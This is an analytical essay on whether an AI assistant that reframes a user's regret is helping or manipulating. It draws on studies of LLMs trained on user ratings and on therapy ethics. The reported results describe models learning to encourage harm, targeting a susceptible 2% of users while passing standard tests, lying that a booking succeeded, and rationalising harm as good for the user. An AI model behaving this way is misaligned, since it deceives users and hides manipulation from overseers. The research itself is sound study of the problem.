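Mara's move from −1.8 to +0.4 therefore looks the same in training whether she asked the assistant for help with her regrets or the assistant learned to prevent complaints. Carroll and colleagues examine eight possible objectives, including one that allows influence only when all the person's possible selves agree to it. They find that each objective either permits influence that people may well object to or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

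### Training a model on users' approval

The example of Bob shows what an AI would gain from changing him, but not whether real training leads an AI to seek such gains. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama 3 8B, a small model even then. Its developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all the situations they tried.

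The researchers had the model talk to simulated users, who gave each reply a score that represented a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model towards the highest-scoring conversations and away from the lowest-scoring ones, and repeated the cycle. Another language model played the users, because training on real people would have been very costly and, with these subjects, perhaps unethical.

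In the therapy setting, each simulated user had a short profile and a problem. One was a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who had smoked for over 25 years and asked whether it was too late to quit. At first, all the users liked replies that supported their habits. Within a few training cycles, the model began to encourage harmful behaviour, and it later supported users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under this training.

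Williams and colleagues recognised that many real people would not reward a therapist for that, so they split the users into a group that would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and a group that preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the profiles hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without the hint.

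An assistant that reframes people's pasts could likewise coach 98 of every 100 users well and manipulate the other two. Tests of average behaviour would probably miss this. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the therapy model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model.

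Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when that data made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

They also tried using a separate language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but it had a strange effect in a setting where the assistant books tickets. The booking system returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give bad scores when told about it. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk them out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

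The lie changes what the user believes about the facts, as reply B does. The question about the weather changes how much the user wants the trip, which is closer to reply A. The filter caught the lie but missed the question, probably because a remark about bad weather is harmless in most conversations.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful reply by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even when such a justification was very hard to make. This reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. At the least, an assistant's explanation that it reframed something for the user's good is weak evidence that this was its reason.

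These experiments have major limitations. The results depend entirely on how the simulated users behave, and Williams and colleagues themselves call one of their settings unrealistic, because users who took up a harmful habit had a good time and could rate the chatbot higher for it. Their argument assumes only that a small minority of real people give feedback that rewards bad replies. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

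Conversations in their main experiments lasted one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. A month of daily conversation with Mara is far longer, and in 2024 their method could not show what training over such a period would do.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish between exploiting a flaw in how users give feedback and changing the users themselves, and they regard their results as exploitation. The smoker already liked hearing that he could carry on. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the model learned to please his existing θ. Moving someone to a new θ is a different skill, although Williams and colleagues note that the mathematics can describe either.

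A related problem appeared in a real product when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Liang and colleagues' experiments with simulated hindsight support OpenAI's remedy, which is to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What hindsight corrects

The shopping chatbot in their experiments knew the price and eight features of each of three products. In the usual form of training, a judge read the customer's conversation and one from a rival shop's chatbot, then picked the better service. In the hindsight form, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first worked out what would happen next, for example that the new television lacked 8K resolution, and the judge learned this before picking. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and kept 1,000 of them back for checking.

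Liang and colleagues measured what customers really got with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a product that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

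They put satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 as well. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two models they trained, with simulated customers:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but mostly bought the wrong thing. The gap also appeared in the experiment with 200 real people, where average true utility was −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the one trained with hindsight. People's immediate ratings correlated with the utility they got for the hindsight chatbot but not for the other one.

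Liang and colleagues tested whether a language model is a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, using ten scenarios with 30 people each. In all ten, most people preferred the same shop as the model, and the model's choices of what to buy matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small number, but the agreement is close.

Hindsight works here because the judge's picture of the outcome no longer depends on the chatbot's claims. Let U(*s*; θ) be what an outcome *s* is worth to a person with preferences θ. A customer who rates the service immediately has to guess *s*, and the rating reflects the average of U(*s*; θ) over those guesses. The chatbot can make the guesses more favorable by exaggerating. A customer who rates in hindsight uses an *s* from the simulator, which doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so exaggeration no longer raises the score. The simulator doesn't have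 to be very good, as the result with the assistant's own small model shows, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says.

Hindsight works well at removing the reward for false forecasts, but it can't correct for facts the judge never sees. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for 950 dollars and another for 770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Since the judge learned only about the product the customer bought, leaving out the cheaper one was unlikely to hurt the chatbot's rating. When the researchers gave the judge the full set of facts, satisfaction and true utility agreed.

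Even a judge with all the facts has standards, and researchers who use the same symbol, θ, disagree about whether an AI can change them. Liang and colleagues use θ for the customer's intrinsic preferences, which stay the same throughout, so the conversation can change what the customer expects but not what an outcome is worth to them. For Carroll and colleagues, θ is what an AI can change.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the limit on the judge's error shrinks as the judge sees further ahead. After *N* steps of hindsight, the error in the judge's comparison is at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible error is 18 with no hindsight, about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. The proof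 assumes that the person's preferences are fixed. If the assistant can change them along the way, more steps reveal more of the outcome but also give the assistant more chances to change how the person values that outcome. The formula leaves out this second effect.

People's judgements of the past can change even when they are certain what happened. Liang and colleagues argue that these judgements should be harder to influence, because people are much less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about outcomes still to come. This is right for many beliefs. It's hard to persuade someone that the television on their wall has 8K when they can see that it hasn't. But Mara is quite certain that she spent 3,000 euros and dislikes the work, and Reply A doesn't need her to be uncertain, because it changes how much the money matters to her. Speer and colleagues' participants also knew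 what had happened to them, and they still felt better about it two months after writing about its good side.

The two replies would therefore score differently under a well-designed later rating. If Mara gets the rating form after the provider has refused her a refund, reply B has failed and may have made her angrier with the assistant than before. But she will never get a letter from the provider showing that she didn't learn what to avoid.

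### What the experiments leave untested

Neither experiment shows a trained model reframing an outcome the user already knows about in order to get a better rating. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant comes closest, but the users it steered away from New York didn't know their booking had failed, and the trip was still ahead of them. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot never spoke to anyone between the outcome and the rating.

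So it remains a prediction, though a plausible one, that training on later ratings would teach an assistant to do this. The models in these experiments quickly found other ways to get a good score, and language models already write comforting reinterpretations fairly well when asked. The long delay might prevent it, because with one rating for a month of conversation, it is hard to identify which of several hundred messages raised the rating. But kind words about past mistakes may be common enough in those conversations that a weak signal is sufficient.

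The shopping experiment would need only one extra stage to test this. After buyers learn that the television lacks 8K, the chatbot would talk to them again before they give their second rating. The researchers would train one chatbot on that rating and another on ratings from buyers who had no second conversation. If the chatbot with the extra conversation got higher ratings and fewer returns, but true utility was no better, it would have learned to change how buyers judge their purchase. The researchers would have to read what it told those buyers to find out whether it had also helped them.

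## Accuracy: whether the new account fits the facts

Anyone reading what the chatbot told those disappointed buyers would probably first check whether it was true. Therapists have had a similar rule since 1974, when Paul Watzlawick, John Weakland and Richard Fisch of the Mental Research Institute published *Change*. The book defined reframing as placing a situation in another frame that "fits the 'facts' of the same concrete situation equally well or even better" and so changes its whole meaning. Most later writers have used this definition, as Mattila notes in *Seeing Things in a New Light* (2001), a Helsinki dissertation on reframing in therapy.

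Their example is an odd choice for a rule about facts because it involves pretense. Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence on a Saturday while other boys go swimming. When his friend Ben makes fun of him, Tom asks whether a boy gets a chance to whitewash a fence every day. Soon the other boys are giving him their belongings for a turn. Tom only pretends to like the work, but he wins them over with a true argument, that boys rarely get to whitewash a fence.

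### Whose facts?

In Mattila's reading, Watzlawick and his co-writers had a practical reason for the rule, which is that clients won't accept a new description that clashes with what they know about their situation. But a client who knows little can accept a false one. Reply B, the false promise of a refund, fits every fact Mara has, and she would discover that it was false only by reading the provider's terms. Mattila's own definition is looser still, since it requires a frame that the client can apply to the situation as well as the old one and doesn't mention facts. A test that separates help from manipulation has to require that the new account fit the facts someone could establish by checking, including those the person hasn't seen yet.

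Some therapists in this tradition doubted that there were any such facts. They held that describing a situation changes it, so there is nothing independent to check the description against. Mattila cites Collier, who objected in 1987 that on this view nobody could tell a true description from a false one, and that giving a false description to alter a situation is manipulative. His example was a family therapy team that told its clients one team member was emotionally disturbed by what the patient was saying.

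Mattila thinks therapists can respect the facts and still allow different descriptions of them, and borrows a comparison with maps. A road map and a relief map of the same countryside can look very different without either being false. Reply A is like switching from one map to the other, while reply B is like drawing a bridge that doesn't exist.

### Testing a thought with the patient

Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, has a procedure for checking whether an account fits the facts. *Cognitive Therapy of Affective Disorders* explains that therapists treat a patient's negative views as hypotheses and teach the patient to weigh the evidence for and against them. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the work into finding the troubling thought (exploration), questioning it (evaluation),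 and replacing it with one that fits the facts better (substitution).

Suppose Mara tells a therapist, "I'm hopeless with money." The therapist asks why she thinks so, and she mentions the course and a gym membership she never used. The therapist then asks whether anything points the other way. Mara says she has never missed the rent, and she bought a good second-hand car. The therapist asks how she chose the car and the course. A friend who knew about cars looked the car over, she says, but for the course she read the brochure and talked to the assistant, and never spoke to anyone who did the job. The therapist asks how she would put it now. "I do all right when I check with someone who knows," she says, "and this time I didn't."

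Mara's new thought still includes the mistake. It also makes a claim that more evidence could overturn, and gives her something to do next time. Positive thinking would have led her to "I'm great with money", which doesn't account for the course and the gym. The procedure can also turn up evidence against the kinder view. If Mara had listed six expensive impulse purchases, a competent therapist would have worked on the impulse buying.

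The therapist could also ask what the assistant knew about her when it recommended the course. If she had told it she hated selling and it recommended a sales course, the advice was poor, however much she learned from it. Reply A leads her away from that question.

It also matters that Mara reached the conclusion herself. The Beck Institute's *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions and Why It Matters* calls it a myth that the therapist's job is to tell clients their thinking is wrong. Padesky (1993), in *Socratic Questioning*, a keynote address in London, contrasted changing minds with guiding discovery. She began with a few questions that she said were not equally useful. One of them started "Don't you think it is a mistake", which more or less supplies the answer. Therapists still argue about this. In *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior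 therapy*, Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether such questioning should inform patients, correct them or dispute what they think.

A chatbot can follow the three steps and still overlook the evidence. The chatbot paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues includes a sample conversation with someone who expects to make a mistake in a conference talk the next day. When the chatbot asks whether they can recall presenting without a mistake, they reply, "Yeah but only a few times." The chatbot calls that a good start, asks why those talks went well, and then praises the conclusion that there is no solid evidence of a mistake tomorrow. But if only a few past talks went without a mistake, that is fairly good evidence that tomorrow's talk will include one. A therapist might have asked whether the earlier mistakes had mattered. Four mental health professionals read the chatbot's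 conversations with 19 young adults and found excessive positivity and leading questions among its faults.

Developers can also reward a change in belief itself. Socrates 2.0, a tool that Held, Pridgen and colleagues describe in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, uses a hidden second model to rate how far the user's belief has shifted, then passes the rating to the AI therapist as a sign of possible progress. Sixty-one adults used the tool for four weeks and reported small improvements in depression, social anxiety and other symptoms (0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations), though the study had no comparison group. The researchers measured symptoms, ease of use and how well people felt they worked with the tool, but not whether the new beliefs were truer than the old ones.

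### Giving a reframing a score for rationality

In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring accuracy. They worked with clinicians to list seven properties of a reframed thought, including rationality. Their example is someone who loses a hackathon, a programming contest, and thinks, "I'll never become a successful programmer." The reply that one lost hackathon doesn't make someone a failure counts as rational because it rests on evidence. "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" is positive but not rational, because nothing supports it.

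They scored rationality with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Given the situation, the original thought and a reframing *R*, the model wrote three explanations of why *R* might be sound and three of why it might be flawed. It then did the same for each explanation, down to a depth of three. The reasoning strength RS of a reframing is

RS(*R*) = P(sound) × (average RS of the explanations for *R*) − P(flawed) × (average RS of the explanations against *R*).

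The two probabilities are how likely GPT-3 was to finish the sentence "This reframed thought is" with "sound" or with "flawed". If the model gave 0.7 to "sound" and 0.3 to "flawed", and the explanations for and against averaged 0.6 and 0.4, the score would be 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30.

The researchers checked the scores against the judgements of 15 mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students, who had compared pairs of reframings. The correlation was moderate, at 0.448, which means that the scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the experts' judgements. A more basic limit is that GPT-3 had only what the person had typed, and the calculation doesn't look anything up. The scores therefore measure whether an account is plausible given the person's story, which helps to catch wild optimism but is not much use for catching a well-made lie. Reply B might score quite well,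 because many course providers do give refunds.

Sharma and colleagues then offered machine-written reframings to 2,067 visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a large charity. When visitors could choose among several versions, they picked highly empathic ones 39.7% of the time and less empathic ones 25.5% of the time. They also preferred versions that addressed their particular situation. They picked very positive versions 29.6% of the time and less positive ones 38.3% of the time. Other visitors saw a single reframing and rated it from 1 to 5. The most rational quarter of the reframings scored 3.91 for relatability, and the least rational quarter scored 3.53. The researchers report no such advantage in how helpful or memorable people found them.

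These results count against the idea that people favor whatever cheers them up most, but a false reframing can also be warm and specific. The visitors were judging thoughts about their own lives a minute or so after reading them, not rating an assistant that had to explain its own earlier mistake, and the researchers measured no clinical outcomes.

### Can an untrue account help?

Some psychologists would say that accuracy is too strict a requirement. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most mentally healthy people rate themselves too highly, overestimate their control over events and expect an unrealistically good future. Taylor and Brown thought these mild, flattering illusions helped people to be happy, care about others and work productively. On this view, a therapist who corrected every one of them might leave the client worse off.

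Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that much of the evidence came from studies with no independent measure of reality. If most people in a study call themselves kinder than average, some of them are right, and the researcher can't tell which. A year later, with David Funder, they compared people's descriptions of themselves with other people's descriptions of them. People who saw themselves more favourably than others saw them tended to have poorer social skills and to be less well adjusted.

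I suspect few readers would want the mild illusions gone in any case, so it matters what the argument would license.

Even if Taylor and Brown are right, they describe vague beliefs that people form for themselves, such as the belief that they drive better than most. The promise of a refund is definite, and Mara will act on it, perhaps by turning down extra work she needs.

Psychodynamic therapy looks for hidden causes of a person's troubles, and clients often feel they have discovered something true. A man may conclude that he chooses distant partners because his father was distant, and feel better for it. In *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* (2008), the philosopher David Jopling argues that such improvements are sometimes placebo effects, in which the insight triggers the mind's own healing powers, much as a dummy pill can, without necessarily being true. He opposes the common claim,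 which he describes in *Much ado to know myself* (2011), that these insights fit the facts "like a key fits a lock".

This doubt may also apply to cognitive therapy. *Three Problems with the Theory of Cognitive Therapy* reports mixed evidence on whether the treatment works for the reasons its theory gives. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) reports that the little research on Socratic questioning suggests it reduces depression from one session to the next.

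So accuracy may not be what makes people feel better, and neither feeling better nor a high later rating is good evidence that an account is accurate. But Jopling's argument doesn't give therapists much of a reason to prefer false accounts. If the content of an insight matters so little, a true one should often work as well as a false one. The exception would be someone whom only a falsehood could comfort, and even then the falsehood may harm other people. For example, a son may stop calling his father because he wrongly believes his father was distant.

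### True statements that mislead

The opposite complaint is that the rule allows too much, because an account can mislead by leaving facts out. The shop chatbot that mentioned only the more expensive of two suitable dishwashers said nothing false. A coaching text from the Library of Professional Coaching quotes the 1974 definition alongside advice to focus on a situation's strengths instead of its weaknesses. That may be good for a discouraged manager, but an investor deciding whether to keep money in the manager's firm needs to hear about the weaknesses.

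Watzlawick and his co-writers also describe, in a passage that Mattila quotes, how a good hypnotist treats whatever the subject does as a success. If the subject's hand rises, the hypnotist says that the trance has begun; if it stays heavy, that the subject is already deeply relaxed; and if the subject laughs, that he has kept his sense of humour even in a trance. Each remark fits what happened, but the hypnotist had one ready for every outcome, so none of them is evidence of a trance.

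The same goes for lessons learned. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, Mara's odds that the advice was good should change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(she hears of a lesson, if the advice was good) / P(she hears of a lesson, if the advice was bad).

If the assistant would find a lesson in any outcome, both probabilities are 1 and her odds should not change. Reply A still led her to judge the advice more favourably.

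Reply A also passes this test, whatever the assistant's reason for sending it. Its words are equally true whether the assistant sends them an hour before the rating form or after three weeks of lost sleep. Mattila recognises that a description can fit the facts and still not be a decent one to offer, and says it would be unethical to help a victim of family violence find new ways to interpret the violence.

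### Beliefs, weights and standards

The rule tightly restricts some changes and barely restricts others, because evidence bears on them differently. Mattila retells a story from the management writer Stephen Covey, who was annoyed by a man whose children were running wild in a subway car. When Covey complained, the man said that they had just come from the hospital, where the children's mother had died an hour earlier, and Covey's irritation vanished. The man's answer changed a belief, as Reply B does. A hospital record could confirm or refute Covey's new belief, but he would have felt the same sympathy if the man had made the story up.

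Reply A changes a weight, and no document settles what that weight should be. But facts such as whether Mara can still pay the rent bear on it, and so do her other choices. If her four lost points stand for 3,000 euros, everything she gained is worth 750 euros under her first weights and 4,500 under her weights after reply A. A friend could ask whether she would pay 3,000 euros today for the same skills and clarity. If she says no, she wouldn't act on the new weight. If she says yes, the new weight at least agrees with her other choices, though it may still not be the right one.

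A third kind of reply changes the standard of comparison. It might remind Mara of the friend who lost 40,000 euros, or suggest that advice is good if she learns from it. Evidence can show whether the friend lost that much and whether such losses are common, but not whether Mara should compare herself with him. She can still test a standard by asking whether she would use it elsewhere. If she judged a plumber by what she learned, flooding her kitchen would count as good work as long as it taught her where to turn off the water.

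Zhan and colleagues gave their models separate instructions to re-examine whether the person is to blame, whether the matter deserves so much attention, and how far the situation agrees with the person's values. The clinicians who judged the replies also looked for factual errors, a check that works best on the question of blame.

### A workable version

To be accurate, the assistant should make no false claims, and no confident claims about things it doesn't know. If it hasn't seen the refund terms, for example, it can tell Mara where to find them. It should also not leave out facts she needs for the judgement or decision in front of her. When it offers one of several readings that fit the facts, it should acknowledge the others.

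Accuracy doesn't require reciting every painful fact. Suppose a widower asks whether he should have noticed his wife's illness sooner. He may have acted sensibly on what he knew, and an earlier appointment might still have helped. He has no decision left to make, so a kind listener can dwell on how sensibly he acted. If he asks directly whether an earlier appointment might have helped, the listener should answer truthfully.

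Mara has to decide what rating to give and whether to complain. A version of reply A that met the criterion might tell her that she now knows what to avoid, but that she could also fairly call the advice poor, since she had said she hated selling. It might add that the provider accepts complaints until the end of the month. This would probably comfort her less than the original reply did. If she is writing late at night and only wants to sleep, the complaint can wait until morning, unless the deadline would pass first.

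## Consent and openness: whether the person agreed and could be told

When Mara writes late at night that she only wants to sleep, she is asking for comfort. She hasn't asked the assistant to change her mind about the 3,000 euros, and she may not know that it could. Even an accurate reply can go beyond what a person asked for, and it can work partly because the person doesn't know why the assistant gave it. Therapists have argued about both problems for decades.

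### What a therapy client agrees to

The American Counseling Association's code of ethics requires counsellors to explain the goals, techniques, limits, risks and benefits of what they propose. Under the code, consent continues throughout counselling, so a signed form at the start isn't enough. Clients may refuse a particular technique or stop altogether, and the counsellor should tell them the likely consequences.

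Suppose Mara sees a cognitive therapist about the course. In the first session the therapist might explain that they will look at how she thinks about the money, that she may come to see the purchase differently, and that going over it could make her feel worse for a week or two. Mara then agrees to a possible change in her judgement before it happens, knowing who will try to bring it about. If the therapist decides two months later that the real trouble is how Mara's father talked about money, and wants her to relive and rewrite a scene from her childhood, the therapist has to ask again because both the aim and the method are new.

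Mara hasn't agreed to every sentence in advance. A therapist who asks how Mara chose her car won't first explain the reason for the question. But Mara has agreed to a kind of influence, and she can question any instance of it as it comes up.

### Instructions that work only if unexplained

Some therapists argued that certain treatments work only if the client doesn't know how. Strategic family therapy developed in the 1960s and 1970s around Jay Haley and the Mental Research Institute, where Watzlawick and his co-writers worked. In this approach, the therapist was in charge of planning the change. Its best-known tool is the paradoxical instruction, in which the therapist tells clients to keep doing what they came to stop. For example, a therapist might tell a couple who quarrel every evening to quarrel at eight o'clock for half an hour. They stop quarrelling if they rebel, and if they obey,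 they find it hard to get angry on schedule.

A team of therapists in Milan used reframing similarly. They might tell a family that a daughter's refusal to eat was a sacrifice to hold the family together, and then send everyone home without discussing it.

Haley thought that people seldom change because someone has explained their problem to them. An explanation also gives a couple something to argue with. Watzlawick added that nobody can avoid influencing the person they are talking to, so therapists who claim not to influence their clients do so without realizing it. In his view, the influence should be judged by whether it serves the patient. A couple who came to therapy to stop quarrelling, and have stopped, might well agree.

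The main argument against this is that clients can't accept or refuse a method that the therapist keeps from them. The therapist also becomes the only person who can judge whether the plan is good. By the late 1980s Harlene Anderson and Harold Goolishian had developed a rival approach, which treated clients as the experts on their own lives and expected therapists to share what they were thinking. Watzlawick's argument doesn't overcome these objections, because even if a therapist can't avoid influencing the couple, the therapist can still tell them what the appointment at eight is for.

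Explaining a technique doesn't always spoil it. Sleep therapists sometimes tell people with insomnia to lie in bed and try to stay awake. They usually explain that trying to fall asleep is part of what keeps people up, and the technique can still help. In a 2010 study, Ted Kaptchuk and his colleagues gave patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills that they openly described as placebos. After three weeks, these patients reported more relief than patients who had received no pills.

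The Milan reframing is different because it depends on the family believing that the therapists mean it. It would stop working if the therapists said, "We don't know whether this is true, but we hope it will unsettle you." So the dispute is mostly about the smaller group of interventions that work only if the client is wrong about what the therapist thinks or wants.

A therapist who needs to withhold the reason for an exercise could still ask for agreement beforehand: "I'll sometimes ask you to do odd things without saying why. You can refuse, and you can ask me about them at the end." Patients in drug trials agree to something similar when they accept that nobody will tell them whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. They know roughly what the researchers are withholding. This arrangement seems fair when a therapist withholds the reason for a method, but it would be much harder to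 defend if the therapist were hiding their own stake in the result.

### What a coach must disclose

The International Coaching Federation, the largest professional body for coaches, covers such stakes in its code of ethics. Before the work starts, coach and client agree on what coaching involves, what stays confidential, who pays, and each side's responsibilities. If an employer is paying, it is also a party to the agreement, so the client knows what the employer will be told. Clients may end the arrangement. Coaches must disclose any payment they get for referring clients elsewhere and deal openly with conflicts of interest, where serving one interest could work against another.

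A coach who had recommended Mara's course and then offered to help her get over it would have such a conflict. He would have to tell her about the conflict, and it might be better to refer her to someone else. If he also earned a bonus based on her satisfaction score, he would need to tell her that before suggesting any silver linings.

Mara's assistant is in much the same position. It gave the advice, it comforts her when the advice turns out badly, and her rating may shape how it behaves in future. She probably knows that companies like good ratings, but she may well not know that a rating can help train the assistant, or that the training could favour replies that make her more forgiving.

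### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Goodin's 1980 theory of manipulation centres on deceptive influence, and others have since applied the idea of hidden influence to online platforms.

Their account compares manipulation with persuasion and coercion. The manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can persuade them by arguing that customers shop later and they will earn more commission, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves, even if a threat leaves them only one acceptable choice. If she manipulates them, they stay late without understanding how she got them to, and the decision is no longer fully theirs.

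If friends who know that you love martinis and shouldn't drink parade the finest martinis in front of you, you can see what they are doing, so giving in would be a poor decision but still your own. Now imagine that different friends, who know that you worry about your weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober, which you agree is better, but you would probably feel tricked if you found out. On the hidden-influence account, only the second group manipulated you.

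So an influence can be truthful and good for you and still be manipulative. The state of Minnesota told its residents that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping to persuade the other 10% to pay. The figure was true, but defenders of the account think the message may have been manipulative, depending on whether people could tell what it was for. Reply A raises the same doubt because it is a true sentence whose purpose Mara may not be able to see.

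The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Defenders answer that it needn't, because people can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But people would have a complaint if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. On this view, people rely on everyday assumptions that are usually true, and an influence is hidden when it makes one of them false.

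This answer works well for Mara's case. She can assume that the assistant is kind to her because she is upset, as she would of a friend. If it gave that reply because similar replies have raised ratings, her assumption is at best half right. However, the same philosophers say that someone must intend the influence to be hidden, and perhaps nobody at the company intended that. Accounts based on the influencer's motives have a similar problem. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by counting manipulative strategies "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often can't tell which they are. That seems the better choice here, since Mara knows equally little about why the reply was kind, whether or not anyone meant to hide the reason.

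### Manipulation in plain sight

Several philosophers argue that manipulation can be open. Anne Barnhill gives the example of blatant guilt trips, and Robert Noggle cites the story of Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so he can beat her to a promotion.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account give the same reply to all three. If the target can't resist, the influence is coercion. If she can resist and doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons, but the decision is hers.

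I doubt that many people would accept this reply in the case of the recovering alcoholic. Her resistance may hold on Monday but give way on Friday after a week of offers, and a colleague who relies on that is doing more than giving her bad reasons. Something similar could happen to a lonely person who talks to an assistant every evening, even if they know it is flattering them.

The disagreement needn't be settled for practical purposes, because both sides accept that manipulation often works through hidden influence. Even if the critics are right that open influence can also be manipulative, concealment is still a good reason to suspect manipulation.

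### The disclosure test

The disclosure test is whether the influence could be openly described to the person while it is happening. It follows from the hidden-influence account. Suppose a reply affects Mara partly because she doesn't know some fact about it that she would care about. Telling her would then weaken the effect or lead her to object. So if the assistant could tell her every such fact while she reads, and she would react much as before, the reply's effect doesn't depend on her not knowing them. To pass the test, the assistant has to be able to disclose these facts, but it doesn't have to do so each time.

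To be open about reply A, the assistant would have to tell Mara at least three things. The first is "I'm going to suggest another way of looking at this", which few people would mind. The second is "It gives more weight to what you learned and less to the fee." Mara might welcome that, or she might answer that the fee is exactly what bothers her, and either response would be useful. The third is "I am describing it this way partly because you will rate me."

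Mara would probably not carry on as before after reading that sentence. She might laugh, get angry, or start wondering whether to complain after all. At the very least, she would discount the comfort, as she would discount an owner's praise for their own restaurant.

A human coach could also say, "I'm putting it this way partly because you are paying me." Mara would learn nothing new from this odd remark, because the fee is in the contract. A friend could say, "partly because I hate seeing you upset", which would, if anything, make the comfort warmer. The sentence about ratings does damage because the interest it reveals is a surprise and concerns the judgement that the reply is changing.

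The assistant may be unable to say the sentence truthfully, because it has no reliable view of why it produced a particular reply. Williams and colleagues' therapy model, for example, nearly always justified harmful replies to itself as good for the user. A more accurate sentence would be, "My developer trains me on ratings like yours, and replies like this one tend to raise them." Only the developer has the training data, so the developer would have to check whether that is true. For the same reason, it would be better to tell users about the arrangement before they start than to rely on the assistant to disclose it mid-conversation.

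Disclosure can also backfire. Earlier research found that people sometimes feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust after the adviser admits a bias. "You will rate me" could easily sound like a plea, as when a waiter mentions how much he depends on tips, and Mara might give a better mark out of politeness. Passing the test therefore requires both telling Mara and leaving her free to act on what she hears, for example by letting her get the same comfort without giving any rating.

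### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant. In the document's version of the disclosure test, it is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out.

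The second half of that heuristic is more useful in Mara's case because it depends on her reaction. An assistant that had learned to regard its comforting as harmless might be comfortable telling her about it.

The document includes an example of honest reframing. A pet has died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and the owner asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. This seems right, and the owner would hardly mind learning why Claude chose those words. But if the owner had asked Claude about the symptoms a week earlier and Claude had said they could wait, the remark about hindsight would be just as true, but it would also excuse Claude.

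OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule. In the versions published in 2025, the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and the examples include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. It's unclear whether this rule covers a habit the model picked up from ratings, since such a habit may not be an agenda. Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, which isn't evidence of how the models actually behave.

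### Whether users notice

Consent and openness matter more if people can't spot manipulation themselves. Shi and colleagues tested this by interviewing 34 people aged 18 to 29 who regularly used chatbots. Each person read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

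| Manipulative reply | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Recommends particular products unasked | 31 of 34 |
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Poses as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Pads out the conversation | 19 of 34 |
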